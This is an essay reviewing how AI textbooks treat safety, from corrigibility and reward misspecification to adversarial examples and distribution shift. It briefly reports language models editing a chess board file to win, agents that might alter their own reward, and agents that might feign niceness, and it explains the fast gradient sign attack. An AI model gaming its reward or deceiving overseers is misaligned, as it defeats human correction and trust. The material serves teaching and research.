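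Byrnes is persuasive on the main point, that Silver and Sutton's proposal relies on people being able to correct an agent but does little to explain why a capable agent would let them. The off-switch theorem showed that an agent certain of its objective gains nothing by accepting a correction. Byrnes is less persuasive when he says that a powerful agent of this kind is almost certainly pretending if it seems nice. His examples show that many simple rewards have dangerous loopholes, but they don't show that every reward a network could learn would have one, and he himself thinks a safe design probably exists. Silver and Sutton also don't claim to have solved the problem. Silver said on a DeepMind podcast that he did not want to claim "that we have the answers" and that making such systems safe would take an enormous amount of research.

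Silver has endorsed the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, while Sutton, in a talk that Byrnes quotes, asked whether people were projecting their fears onto AIs that "don't even exist yet". Byrnes points out that Silver and Sutton's own chapter is about systems that don't exist yet, and that they readily predict what those systems will be able to do. Sutton also sounds less concerned in the talk than at the end of the 2018 textbook, where he and Barto say that warnings about agents learning in the real world need to be heeded.

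In section 3.1 of the first edition, Sutton and Barto place the calculation of the reward outside the agent, because the reward defines the task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". They say the agent may nevertheless understand everything about how its environment works. For a backgammon program, placing the reward outside the agent is only a matter of definition, since the program has no way to change its own scoring. The assumption that an agent cannot change its reward has become harder to take for granted since 1998.

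It matters more for an agent that can run commands on a computer. In Palisade's chess experiments, some language models edited the file that recorded the pieces' positions. An agent with the same kind of access to the program that calculates its reward might be able to change the reward without doing anything its designer wanted.

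## Poole and Mackworth: social impact in every chapter

David Poole and Alan Mackworth, of the University of British Columbia, added a section called "Social Impact" to every chapter of *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* in its third edition (2023). Earlier editions left their main discussion of safety to the end, much as Sutton and Barto's book does. The new section in the reinforcement learning chapter lists five ways a learning agent can cause accidents. All three editions are free online, so readers can compare them.

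### From the last chapter to all of them

The first edition (2010) discusses social impact in its closing chapter, in a section called *Social and Ethical Consequences*. The section starts with self-driving cars, which could prevent road deaths but might also lead to robot tanks. Poole and Mackworth then ask whether people can trust robots, and what ethical codes robots and their designers need. They ask 13 questions in three paragraphs and answer very few of them.

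Poole and Mackworth start with the novelist Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which require a robot to protect people, obey them and preserve itself, in that order of priority. They observe that Asimov's plots mostly arise from the gap between what people intend a robot to do and what it does, or between literal and sensible readings of laws that nobody has put into a formal language. This is the problem of reward misspecification, though they don't use that term here or connect the problem with the reward functions that engineers write.

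By the second edition (2017), the same section, now in chapter 16, *Retrospect and Prospect*, had grown from about 10,000 characters to 18,000. Poole and Mackworth had written in 2010 that the dangers of robotic warfare were "luckily" still science fiction, but in 2017 they wrote that these dangers were becoming a reality. They also added a passage on AI safety, which they treat mainly as a matter of trust, with two sentences on value alignment. For example, a user can't easily tell whether a face recognition system learned from biased photographs, because the photographs may be secret and the user can't learn anything about them from the network's internal numbers. Poole and Mackworth suggest giving a system only partial autonomy until experience shows that people can trust it, or using inverse reinforcement learning to learn a user's values and align the system with them.

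The 2017 edition also introduces the singularity, the point at which computers no longer need people to create more powerful computers. Poole and Mackworth call it "not implausible" because robots already make machines in factories that employ few people. This argument is weak because assembling machines to someone else's design doesn't involve designing better ones. More interestingly, they suggest that a company with computers is more intelligent than any single computer, so companies might be the first to act without effective human oversight.

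The 2010 and 2017 prefaces do not mention social impact. The 2023 preface lists the new sections and a new chapter, "The Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence", and says it is "imperative" for everyone who works on AI to understand the effects their work might have. The chapter is in Part VI, "The Big Picture", the last part before the end matter. The closing chapter of the 2010 edition was in a part with the same name, so Poole and Mackworth kept the topic at the end of the book and also added it to the other chapters.

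The "Social Impact" sections don't necessarily discuss safety. According to the preface, each covers "either beneficial applications or harmful impacts of AI, and often both", so one could be entirely about how a chapter's techniques help doctors. The new chapter, which the publisher, Cambridge University Press, says is about social, ethical and regulatory impacts, may also fall largely outside the four kinds of material counted here. Section 13.10, in the reinforcement learning chapter, is a much clearer case of material that counts.

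### Five problems and a delivery robot

Poole and Mackworth take the five problems in section 13.10 from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a paper by Amodei, Olah and colleagues for machine learning researchers. The paper defines accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may result from poor design. Amodei and colleagues thought that discussing accidents in terms of superintelligence often led to needless speculation, and they chose problems that researchers could already study in experiments. Their list therefore suits a textbook, because a lecturer can teach it without taking a position on the singularity.

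Amodei and colleagues use an office-cleaning robot to illustrate the problems. Poole and Mackworth mostly use a delivery robot, one of four imaginary agents that recur throughout their book.

| Problem | The delivery robot's mistake | Advice to the designer |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | It spills coffee on the carpet or runs over cats | None |
| Reward hacking | It throws the mail away, or hides to avoid new tasks | None |
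| Scalable oversight | No new example | None |
| Safe exploration | It hits people or throws coffee while experimenting | Let it explore only where safety constraints apply |
| Distribution shift | No example | Make it robust, or quick to adapt |

Poole and Mackworth explain that a robot told to be as quick as possible may find that the best route does some damage as a side effect, and that a designer can't list every kind of damage in advance. They add that a robot working outdoors may be unable to avoid running over ants. This rules out the simple solution of forbidding all side effects. Somebody has to decide that ants matter less than cats, or not at all.

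In both reward hacking examples, the robot can score well without delivering anything because its reward depends on how little it has left to do.

The paragraph on scalable oversight is the least successful. Poole and Mackworth write that scalable oversight "occurs when" a person is giving rewards but can't give unlimited feedback, which makes it sound like the name of the difficulty. Amodei and colleagues use the term for something designers want, a way to get good behaviour from limited supervision. In their example, a cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers but put lost phones aside. People in the office wouldn't put up with being asked about every object for long, so the robot has to learn from a few answers. Section 13.10 doesn't mention RLHF, a partial solution that companies were already using to train chatbots when the third edition came out. In RLHF, people compare some of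 a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their judgements and supplies the rest of the feedback.

Safe exploration comes closest to having a method, but Poole and Mackworth state the requirement without explaining how to meet it. Some arithmetic would show why a penalty alone isn't enough. A common way to explore is to take a random action a small fraction of the time. If a robot does this on 10 per cent of its steps, and one of its five possible actions is dangerous, then

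dangerous steps = 0.10 × 0.20 × 1,000 = 20 in every 1,000

With a large penalty, the robot learns not to choose the dangerous action deliberately, but it still takes that action at random just as often. To prevent this, the designer has to remove the action from the list of things to try, which requires knowing in advance that it is dangerous.

On distribution shift, Poole and Mackworth say only that the environment will differ from the training environment and keep changing. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot that learned to clean an office and then uses the same strategies on a factory floor, where they could be dangerous. The diagnostic assistant, another of the textbook's own agents, would also have made a good example, because a hospital's patients can differ greatly from those whose records the assistant was trained on.

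Poole and Mackworth's list is less precise than the original paper's in two ways. They define accidents as unintended "or" harmful behaviour, so a brilliant move by a chess program would count as an accident if its programmers hadn't expected it. They also leave out Amodei and colleagues' grouping of the problems by where the design went wrong. Side effects and reward hacking come from a mistaken objective. Oversight is difficult when the designer could judge the robot's behaviour correctly but can't practically do so often. Unsafe exploration and distribution shift can cause harm even if the objective is right. The grouping helps in choosing a fix. A penalty for spilling coffee may correct a mistaken objective, but it won't help a robot that learned from a good reward in a different building from the one where it works.

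### A method the section could have taught

Amodei and colleagues not only warn about side effects but also propose ways to address them. One is to penalise the robot for changing its environment, an idea that appears as "low impact" in the slides on Russell and Norvig's ethics chapter. The difficulty is deciding what to measure the changes against, and an example with small numbers shows how much this choice matters.

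Suppose a robot delivering coffee loses 1 point per second. The direct route takes 20 seconds but knocks over a plant, and a longer route takes 25 seconds and disturbs nothing. While the robot is out, somebody moves three chairs for a meeting. Putting them back would take the robot another 6 seconds. The designer adds a penalty of 10 points for each object, other than the coffee, that ends up out of place. "Out of place" could mean different from how the room was at the start, or different from how it would have been if the robot had done nothing.

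| What the robot does | Score for speed only | With penalty, compared with the start | With penalty, compared with doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the direct route | **−20** | −60 | −30 |
| Takes the longer route | −25 | −55 | **−25** |
| Takes the longer route and puts the chairs back | −31 | **−31** | −61 |

Each column has a different best option, shown in bold. A robot that optimizes only for speed knocks over the plant. One that compares the room with how it started undoes the preparations for the meeting. Amodei and colleagues warn about this behavior, saying that such an agent will resist every source of change, including other people's actions. A robot that compares the room with how it would have been had the robot done nothing makes the sensible choice.

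Doing nothing isn't always a safe baseline, because a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it. Amodei and colleagues suggest comparing against a safe but inefficient way of doing the task instead. The result of the comparison also depends on how the designer describes the room. A spinning fan is constantly changing if the description records the angle of its blades, but not if it records only that the fan is on.

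"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also considers penalising the robot's influence, so that it would avoid taking a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it didn't plan to pour any. One existing measure, empowerment, is roughly the amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about the future state of the world. It measures how precise the agent's control is, but not how much is at stake. A button that cuts off power to a million houses counts as only one bit, because the agent can either press it or not. Penalising empowerment could also lead a robot to break a vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

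Poole and Mackworth could reply that none of this is settled enough for an introductory textbook. They say in the preface that they have resisted covering every recent advance and prefer techniques that have proven successful. Amodei and colleagues call their own ideas on side effects and reward hacking preliminary, but they say that a sizeable body of research already existed on safe exploration and distribution shift. The defence is therefore weakest for these last two problems, each of which Poole and Mackworth cover in about 60 words. For all five problems, they direct readers to the references in the original paper.

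Section 13.10 has about 400 words, or roughly one printed page, though this is an estimate because the online text has no page numbers. It contains no equations or exercises. The 2017 closing chapter did have exercises, the first about whether a company could build a tool to predict elections for large corporations.

Poole and Mackworth provide Python code for most of the book's algorithms and suggest that variants of it can serve as exercises. A lecturer could use this code to set better exercises, such as asking students to remove one penalty from a robot's reward, retrain the robot, and describe how its behavior changes.

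### Safety inside the technical chapters

The argument for putting this material in a chapter on algorithms is that students can use it straight away. Someone who has just learned how an agent maximises reward can understand why the agent might hide from new tasks. Similarly, according to a description of the third edition, students can understand the impact of techniques "as they learn them".

Eckroth, who teaches at Stetson University, goes further and complains that courses too often treat ethics as "a side concern", separate from the usual topics. He shows how it arises in five of those topics. In knowledge representation, for example, a program that sorts all relationships into "friends", "married" and "it's complicated" may draw unfair conclusions about people who fit none of these. In robotics, it could be disastrous if faulty software fails to send a "stop motor" command, or if there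 is confusion when control passes from the machine to a person.

His example from search is the most closely tied to an algorithm. A*, a standard method for finding routes, adds the time taken so far to an estimate of the time remaining, and explores the lowest total first. It guarantees the fastest route only if its estimates are never too high. Suppose an ambulance can reach a hospital in 10 minutes by a bridge or 12 by a tunnel, and the bridge is 4 minutes away and the tunnel 5. The program correctly estimates 7 more minutes from the tunnel but wrongly estimates 9 from the bridge, where the true figure is 6. The totals are then

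bridge: 4 + 9 = 13

tunnel: 5 + 7 = 12

The program takes the tunnel and arrives two minutes late. Eckroth would say that a company selling this as A* has exposed its customers to a risk that nobody has measured. The ethical lesson here is the same as the mathematical condition.

In his short essay, Eckroth makes an argument but gives no evidence about what students learn. Most of his examples concern reliability and trust. Only the one on probabilistic reasoning, where a designer has to estimate utilities, comes close to the question of whether a machine has the right objective. A textbook could follow his advice in every chapter without covering value alignment or advanced AI.

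By this standard, Poole and Mackworth's arrangement is a compromise. They put the material in the right chapter, but in a separate section whose heading could easily lead a busy student to skip it. They could have integrated it more fully by introducing the example of mail put in the garbage when the chapter first explained rewards.

Course time is another limit. *AI Toolkit* reports that the ACM and IEEE recommendations, known as CS2023, emphasise ethics, fairness, trust and explainability. But the three hours they suggest are only about a week of lectures. Spread over 15 weekly topics, that is 12 minutes each, which is enough to describe the five problems but probably not enough to work through a method for any of them. Some of the time also has to cover applications.

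A technical exercise can make better use of those minutes. In an interactive *AI Toolkit* notebook on how neural networks learn, students train a small network to recognise handwritten digits and then show it a checkerboard, which it may confidently label as a 4. They then replace the zeros in the training data with random images labelled "not a digit" and retrain the network. It usually learns to reject the checkerboard, although the notebook describes the experiment as only partially successful.

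Lisa Meeden, one of the creators, used these notebooks in a course on ethics and technology that she taught with a philosopher at Swarthmore College. Students wrote philosophy papers and did labs. One said the labs helped put the arguments from class into context, while some of the computing students wanted the labs to be more technical. These few selected comments give some reason to keep ethical arguments close to technical work, but they can't show whether students learn more from integrated material, since everyone took the same combined course.

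### The case for a separate chapter

Some questions need more room than the end of a technical chapter allows. In *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses*, Burton, Koenig and colleagues (2017) want students to know at least three approaches to ethics, based on duties, good consequences for the greatest number of people, and good character. A student is unlikely to learn to use all three from a one-page discussion of robots and coffee. The paper includes advice both on adding ethics to a general AI course and on teaching it separately.

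Burton and colleagues say that most American students who haven't studied ethics judge actions by their consequences without realising there is any other way, and often look too narrowly at who is affected. Reinforcement learning may encourage this habit, because it also evaluates actions by their total reward. A student might conclude that the only question about the ants is how many points each one is worth. A philosopher could ask whether points are the right way to think about the ants, but it is much easier to bring in a philosopher for one chapter than for every chapter.

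Lecturers are also less likely to leave out a separate chapter by accident, because they can skip it only by deciding to. Poole and Mackworth designed their book so that lecturers can choose topics and vary the order, as long as students have covered what each topic requires. A course that leaves out reinforcement learning also leaves out section 13.10, although the problems that Amodei and colleagues describe aren't confined to reinforcement learning. Distribution shift, for example, also affects a program that only sorts photographs.

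Poole and Mackworth's website has the complete text with stable links, so a lecturer can assign section 13.10 alone or all the Social Impact sections together. Simon Prince's separate ethics chapter is therefore not much easier to assign, though ease of assignment is the usual argument for a separate chapter.

A better argument for a separate safety chapter is that lecturers can replace it more easily when it dates. Poole and Mackworth's editions came out seven and six years apart, and between editions they change the online text only to correct errors. Their advice on accidents will therefore stay as it was in 2023 for some years, while the older algorithms in the same chapter will hardly date. A lecturer can replace a whole safety chapter with something newer by changing one line of the reading list, but replacing scattered paragraphs in 15 technical chapters takes far more work. The book's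 slides may help, since Poole and Mackworth plan to release new versions every April, August and December.

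## Goodfellow and Bishop: robustness as a technical property

Poole and Mackworth tell students plainly that a learning agent can cause accidents. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), in *Deep Learning*, teach students how to fool an image classifier and how to make it harder to fool, but they present this mainly as a way to improve its accuracy. Christopher Bishop's textbooks of 2006 and 2024 raise the question of whether a mathematical text needs to cover safety at all. *Deep Learning* and both Bishop textbooks are free to read online.

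### How to fool a classifier

Section 7.13, "Adversarial Training", of Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's book starts with a discovery by Christian Szegedy and other researchers. Neural networks that matched human accuracy on ordinary images were wrong almost 100 per cent of the time on images that the researchers had altered to fool them. A person often couldn't tell the altered image from the original. Goodfellow (2018) says in lecture slides that Szegedy's paper introduced the term "adversarial examples", and that Battista Biggio and others made a similar discovery at about the same time, in 2013.

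The best-known example is a photograph of a panda. A network called GoogLeNet labelled it correctly with 57.7 per cent confidence. After a change too small to see, the network labelled it a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. *MIT Deep Learning Chapter 7.13*, a reader's notes on the section, gives the formula behind the change:

altered image = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y is its correct label, θ is the set of numbers the network has learned, and J is the loss, which measures how wrong the network is. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows, for each pixel, whether making it slightly brighter would raise or lower the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every pixel changes by the same tiny amount ε (0.007 for the panda) in whichever direction increases the loss. This is the fast gradient sign method, which is fast because it needs only one gradient calculation.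 Training a network uses the same kind of calculation, but to adjust θ so that the loss falls.

Researchers first suspected that such attacks worked because deep networks are extremely nonlinear. In *Explaining and Harnessing* (2014), Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy argued that linear behaviour is enough when there are many inputs. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight and adds up the results, and the average size of a weight is 0.1. An attacker changes each input by 0.01, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. All the changes then push the total the same way:

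change in output = 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.0

If a positive output means "gibbon", an image that scored −0.5 now scores +0.5. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. If every weight has size 0.1, random changes would typically shift the score by about 0.1 × 0.01 × √1,000, or 0.03, about thirty times less than the shift of 1 here. A classifier can therefore handle random noise from a grainy camera well and still fail against an attacker.

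*A New Angle on L2 Regularization* challenges this explanation, partly because the real differences between images also add up over the inputs. Suppose pandas and gibbons differ by 0.05 per input in the direction of the weights. With 1,000 inputs, their outputs differ by 5 and the attack moves the output by 1. With 10,000 inputs, those figures are 50 and 10. The attack covers a fifth of the gap in both cases, so a large number of inputs can't be the whole explanation. The calculation correctly shows how the attack works, but it is less convincing about why networks are vulnerable.

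### Robustness as a route to accuracy

Section 7.13 is part of a chapter on regularisation, which means methods that help a model do well on new data, often by discouraging it from fitting the quirks of its training data. The section says that the implications of adversarial examples for computer security are "beyond the scope of this chapter". It discusses adversarial examples because training on altered images can reduce a network's error on ordinary ones. For each training image, a program makes an altered copy, keeps the correct label, and uses both for training. This trains the network to give the same answer when an image changes slightly.

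The section adds that purely linear models, such as logistic regression, can't learn to resist these attacks. To see why using the earlier numbers, suppose a photograph scores 0.8, where anything above zero means "panda". The attack subtracts 1.0 and leaves −0.2. Halving all the weights would halve the effect of the attack to 0.5, but it would also halve the original score to 0.4, so the attack would still succeed. The model could rely on fewer, more informative inputs, but its response to a change would still be proportional to the size of the change. A neural network's output, by contrast, can stay almost constant close to each training image and then change steeply somewhere between the pandas and the gibbons.

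Adversarial training can also use unlabelled data. Suppose a network classifies an unlabelled photograph as probably a bird but possibly a plane. A program finds a small change to the photograph that is likely to alter this classification, then trains the network to classify both versions the same way. Researchers call the altered photograph a virtual adversarial example. The method works if the network's classifications are usually right. If the photograph actually shows a plane, the training will make the network more consistently wrong about it.

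In slides for a lecture at Berkeley, Goodfellow (2016) reported error rates for sorting news articles by topic. The baseline model misclassified 7.40 per cent of articles. Adversarial training reduced this to 7.12 per cent, virtual adversarial training to 7.05 per cent, and the two together to 6.97 per cent. These gains are useful for sorting news, but the error rates were measured on ordinary text, so they don't show how often an attacker would succeed.

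### What *Deep Learning* leaves out

Section 7.13 takes up two of the book's 720 pages of main text, or 0.3 per cent. In an electronic copy, it starts on page 268 and the next section starts on page 270. Two other sections cover related kinds of robustness. One is a page on random noise, and the other is five pages on transfer learning and domain adaptation, which concern distribution shift. Including both raises the share to 1.1 per cent.

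None of the headings listed by Goodfellow and colleagues mentions alignment, safety, ethics or misuse, although the text under them may touch on these subjects. The section on adversarial training explicitly places security outside the scope of its chapter but gives no reason, and no later heading covers security either.

Some of what such a reader would find is simple enough for an introductory course. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, an article on common misconceptions, explains that an attacker doesn't need access to the target system. Adversarial examples often work on several models trained for the same task, so the attacker can train their own model, find images that fool it, and use them against the target. The article also points out that refusing to classify suspicious inputs has limits as a defense, since a spammer may still benefit if the filter can't decide what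 to do with an email.

The choice of ε also matters in practice. The panda example uses a tiny ε so that nobody notices the change, but real attackers don't always have to hide their changes. A driver may see a strange sticker on a road sign and ignore it. A network that resists every change of 0.007 per pixel could still fail if someone changes a few pixels by a large amount. Whether it is robust enough depends on what an attacker can do and how much harm a mistake would cause, which the formula doesn't cover.

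The book came out in 2016, the same year as "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", too late for its authors to make much use of that paper. Bengio later chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, so the book's lack of a safety section is a poor guide to his present views. The book has not changed to reflect those views, and according to its website, the authors make only small corrections because it is complete and in print.

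### What "robust" meant in 2006

Bishop's *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* (2006) was published seven years before Szegedy's discovery. In statistics texts of that period, "robust" usually means resistant to outliers. Bishop's main example, which has a three-page section, is Student's t distribution. It resembles the normal distribution but gives more probability to values far from the centre.

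Suppose five patients in an emergency department wait 9, 10, 10, 11 and 60 minutes to see a doctor. Someone who fits a bell curve estimates its centre by the ordinary average, which is 20 minutes, longer than four of the five patients waited. A Student's t distribution gives each value a weight:

weight = (ν + 1) / (ν + distance from the centre²)

The number ν controls how much probability lies far from the centre. The formula here assumes a scale of 1. With ν = 3, the patient who waited an hour gets less than one eight-hundredth of the weight of a patient who waited 10 minutes, and the estimate is 10.02 minutes. As ν grows very large, the distribution becomes a bell curve and all the weights approach 1, as *Heavy-Tailed ML Estimators* explains.

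This kind of robustness protects a model from outliers in its training data, but not from altered pictures it is given after training. The two meanings of robustness overlap when an attacker can tamper with the training data, one of the stages shown in a diagram of attacks on machine learning in Goodfellow's 2018 slides. A Student's t distribution would give very little weight to a false record with an extreme value, but a careful attacker would choose false values that look normal.

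Robustness to outliers can also conflict with safety. The robust method almost eliminates the effect of the hour-long wait, which is sensible if the number was a typing error. But if a patient with a heart attack really waited an hour, it is the most important number in the data. The hospital can't tell from the mathematics which of these happened.

Bishop comes closer to the modern meaning in three sections on invariance in the chapter on neural networks. A search for the word "robust" might miss these sections, which take up six pages, or 0.9 per cent of the main text. They cover changes that should not affect the answer, such as moving a handwritten digit slightly to the left. One method trains the network on shifted copies of each digit. Another, tangent propagation, penalises the network when its output changes as the digit moves. Goodfellow and colleagues cover tangent propagation immediately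 after adversarial training. The main difference is that Bishop's methods require a designer to think of the harmless changes in advance, whereas the fast gradient sign method searches for a change that the network handles badly.

Bishop's book has 431 exercises, far more than most of the books considered here. Its contents pages list no section on ethics or safety.

### Durable ideas

Christopher Bishop's book with his son Hugh is also called *Deep Learning*. It has 20 chapters, 649 pages and exercises of varying difficulty. According to the publisher's page, the Bishops concentrate on ideas "likely to endure the test of time" because deep learning is changing rapidly.

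This is a reason to leave out anything that will soon be out of date, whether or not it concerns safety. On its page for the book, the publisher uses "robust" in a third sense, promising students "a robust foundation" for later specialisation. The page doesn't show how much the book covers adversarial inputs, bias or RLHF, but many mathematical textbook writers would probably endorse its principle for choosing material.

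Goodfellow ended his Berkeley slides on adversarial examples by saying that attacking is easy and defending is difficult. Over the next two years, researchers proposed many defences that hid or distorted the gradient an attacker would use. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) reports that two investigations then tested a range of defences, and that only the approach based on adversarial training kept a significant improvement. A textbook with a long chapter on the latest defences could therefore have taught students several methods that didn't work.

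The defence that Goodfellow and colleagues did include, adversarial training, has proved durable, though they chose it partly for its effect on ordinary accuracy. The calculation with 1,000 inputs will also stay correct, as will other work relevant to safety, such as the off-switch theorem and the 1999 result that a designer can add certain bonuses to a reward without changing the best behaviour. A rule in favour of durable ideas excludes advice about particular products and most discussion of current laws, but not robustness or reward design.

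Adversarial training's success in 2018 was only relative. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* describes a model that was competitive with the leading defence of the time against some attacks, despite having about a hundredth as many parameters. That comparison and the two investigations are now eight years old, so they can't show how well current systems resist attack. A lecturer who teaches section 7.13 today needs to add something more recent.

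### Is the choice of objective a technical subject?

Another defence of a purely mathematical textbook is that its authors may have no training in ethics, and that students would learn more from someone who has that training. This is a good argument against asking a statistician to write a chapter on moral philosophy. Simon Prince dealt with the problem by writing his textbook's chapter *Deep Learning and Ethics* (2023) with a philosopher.

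The argument is weaker for leaving out the choice of objective, which mathematical textbooks already partly cover. In his 2006 book, Bishop spends ten pages of the first chapter on decision theory, including how to minimise an expected loss and which loss functions to use for predicting numbers. We can see how much this choice matters in the hospital's data. Suppose the hospital wants to give new patients a single number for how long they will wait.

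| How the hospital measures error | Best number for the five waits |
|---|---|
| Square of the error | 20 minutes |
| Size of the error | 10 minutes |
| Size of the error, counted nine times over if the patient waits longer than promised | 60 minutes |

Each answer is optimal for its own loss function. A student can prove this with the methods in Bishop's book, but has to talk to patients to find out which loss function is right. Choosing the wrong one is reward misspecification, which can happen even in a problem that has only five numbers and doesn't involve a robot. An optimiser will do equally well on any of the three loss functions, so the hospital can't tell from a low loss that it has made this mistake.

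Sometimes nobody can write a suitable loss function. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Nathan Lambert explains that RLHF arose mainly for problems that are hard to specify. He writes that people can't precisely model what they want from a language model's answers, so developers use data about people's preferences as a proxy. How to collect that data and how far to trust a model trained on it are questions about statistics as much as about values.

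Adversarial examples affect how far such a proxy can be trusted. In his Berkeley slides, Goodfellow imagines a "universal engineering machine" that makes inventions by searching for the input with the best predicted performance. For example, an engineer could train a network to predict a car's fuel economy from its design, then have a program adjust the design to raise the prediction. But this is almost the same procedure as the fast gradient sign method. The program may find an excellent car, or a design that fools the network and wouldn't work if built.

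The same thing can happen when developers train a language model against a learned reward. Its answers may score highly because they are good or because they exploit a mistake in the reward model. Goodfellow and colleagues treat adversarial examples as a problem of classifying pictures, but anyone who optimises against a learned objective faces a version of the same problem, even without an attacker. A student who has read section 7.13 knows enough to test this by training a small network to score designs, searching for the highest-scoring design, and measuring how good that design really is.

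## Murphy: distribution shift and decisions under uncertainty

Goodfellow and colleagues study inputs that somebody has altered on purpose, but systems more often fail because the world they work in differs from the data they learned from. Kevin Murphy, a researcher at Google, gives this problem a 36-page chapter in *Probabilistic Machine Learning: Advanced Topics* (Murphy, 2023), far more than either Goodfellow or Bishop spends on any kind of robustness. He writes much less about whether a system has the right objective, mostly in a separate text on reinforcement learning that he keeps revising. All of these texts are free online.

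### From one book to two

Murphy's *Machine Learning* (2012) had 1,200 pages and won the De Groot prize for statistics books. In an endorsement on Murphy's website, Emily Fox of Stanford says she repeatedly chose it as the main textbook for undergraduate, master's and PhD students. By March 2020, his draft of a second edition had reached about 1,600 pages with many topics still to come, and MIT Press told him to split it. In the preface to *Probabilistic Machine Learning: An Introduction* (Murphy, 2022), he says that nearly all the 2012 material is kept, divided between the two new books.

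None of the 28 chapters in the 2012 book is about distribution shift, interpretability or reinforcement learning. Researchers had already written a good deal about shift. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), a collection that Joaquin Quiñonero-Candela and others edited for the same publisher, has sections on most of the cases described below. Murphy's general textbook did not cover shift until about a decade later.

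The *Introduction* has sections on robust linear regression and robust logistic regression, but "robust" there mostly means resistant to outliers, the word's older sense. Murphy marks both sections with an asterisk, which he uses for advanced material that an introductory course can skip.

Murphy discusses safety in section 1.6.3, "Caveats", less than a page at the end of the first chapter. He warns that it is hard to write a loss function that captures everything people want, so a machine may hack its reward. He treats this as a case of the alignment problem and refers readers to works including "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and Russell's *Human Compatible*. He summarises Russell's idea that a machine should infer the reward from human behaviour, but adds that imitating past behaviour too closely may be undesirable, partly because the available data can be biased.

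Murphy then offers an alternative in which AI supplies better tools and people keep making the decisions. He concedes that the difference shrinks as the tools become more autonomous. The page covers a lot and appears where most students will see it, but it contains no mathematics, and chapter 1 has no exercises.

### How data can change

Much of machine learning theory assumes that training examples and later examples are independent and identically distributed (iid), meaning that they are drawn independently from the same distribution. LessWrong's *Distributional Shifts* points out that this assumption sometimes lets researchers prove that a method generalises well. But people usually say a model generalises well if it copes with somewhat different data. Murphy's chapter "Beyond the iid assumption" covers this harder kind of generalisation.

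Let x be an input, such as a patient's scan, and y its label, such as "ill" or "healthy". There are two ways to split up the probability of seeing both:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x) = p(y) × p(x | y)

Each of Murphy's four main types of shift changes one factor and leaves its partner alone.

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | How common each scan is | The chance of illness, given the scan | The hospital starts to see older patients |
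| Concept | The chance of illness, given the scan | How common each scan is | Doctors adopt a stricter definition of the disease |
| Label | How common the illness is | The scans that ill and healthy people have | There is an outbreak |
| Manifestation | The scans that ill or healthy people have | How common the illness is | A new variant affects a different part of the lung |

MIT's 2024 machine learning course notes add a case in which a single transformation relates the new inputs to the old. For example, a new scanner might make every image darker. An engineer who can work out the transformation can undo it.

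Which type of shift is plausible often depends on what causes what. A disease causes its symptoms, so the symptoms of ill people may well stay the same when the disease becomes more common. University of Pennsylvania lecture notes use the term anti-causal learning for predicting a cause, such as a disease, from its effects. If a model instead predicts patients' future health from their present health, covariate shift is the more natural assumption, though, according to MIT slides on the subject, the relation between present and future health usually changes too.

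Without new labels, engineers have to assume that something stays the same. In the worst case the MIT slides consider, every label flips and the model gives the wrong diagnosis every time, even though the scans look the same as before.

### Correcting a diagnosis

Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on records in which half of the patients are ill. It reports a probability of 0.9 that a certain patient is ill. A clinic then uses the same classifier to screen the public, only 5 per cent of whom are ill, and gets 0.9 for a visitor with the same scan. To correct this figure, the clinic multiplies the probability of each label by that label's new frequency divided by its old one:

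ill: 0.9 × 0.05/0.50 = 0.09

healthy: 0.1 × 0.95/0.50 = 0.19

corrected probability of illness = 0.09/(0.09 + 0.19) ≈ 0.32

Counting people gives the same answer. If 9 per cent of ill people and 1 per cent of healthy people have a scan like this, then among 10,000 hospital patients, 450 ill and 50 healthy people would have it, so nine in ten of those with the scan would be ill. Among 10,000 visitors to the clinic, 45 ill and 95 healthy people would have it, and 45/140 is 0.32. The scan is still evidence of illness, since it raises the probability from 5 per cent to 32 per cent, but most visitors who have it are healthy.

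Murphy covers the mathematics for this in chapter 2 of the *Introduction*, where he illustrates Bayes' rule with a test for COVID-19. He paused work on the book in 2020 to help develop the risk score in Google's exposure notification app.

The correction is valid under label shift, which requires that ill visitors to the clinic have the same distribution of scans as ill patients in the hospital, and likewise for healthy people. The original 0.9 must also have been accurate in the hospital, meaning that nine in ten patients with that score were ill.

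Both conditions can fail. Screening tends to find a disease early, when it may be harder to see on a scan. If only 3 per cent of the clinic's ill visitors had such a scan, there would be 15 ill people for every 95 healthy people with one, and the correct probability of illness would be about 0.14. Illness might also be rarer at the clinic only because its visitors are younger. If the classifier already takes age into account, this is covariate shift, and the correction would make the prediction worse, because 0.9 is still right for someone of the same age with the same scan.

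So the correct probability for a reported 0.9 could be 0.9, 0.32 or 0.14, depending on why the clinic differs from the hospital. The formula is easy to learn, but choosing among these figures takes some knowledge of medicine and of who visits the clinic.

The clinic may not know that 5 per cent of its visitors are ill. Under label shift, it can estimate this without diagnosing anyone. Suppose the classifier flagged 80 per cent of ill patients and 10 per cent of healthy patients in the hospital, and now flags 13.5 per cent of the clinic's visitors. If q is the share who are ill, then

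0.80q + 0.10(1 − q) = 0.135, so q = 0.05

### Noticing a shift and adapting to it

The usual remedy for covariate shift is to give more weight to training examples that resemble the new data. According to University of Pennsylvania's *Distribution Shift* (2024), the weight for each input is

weight = how common the input is now ÷ how common it was in training

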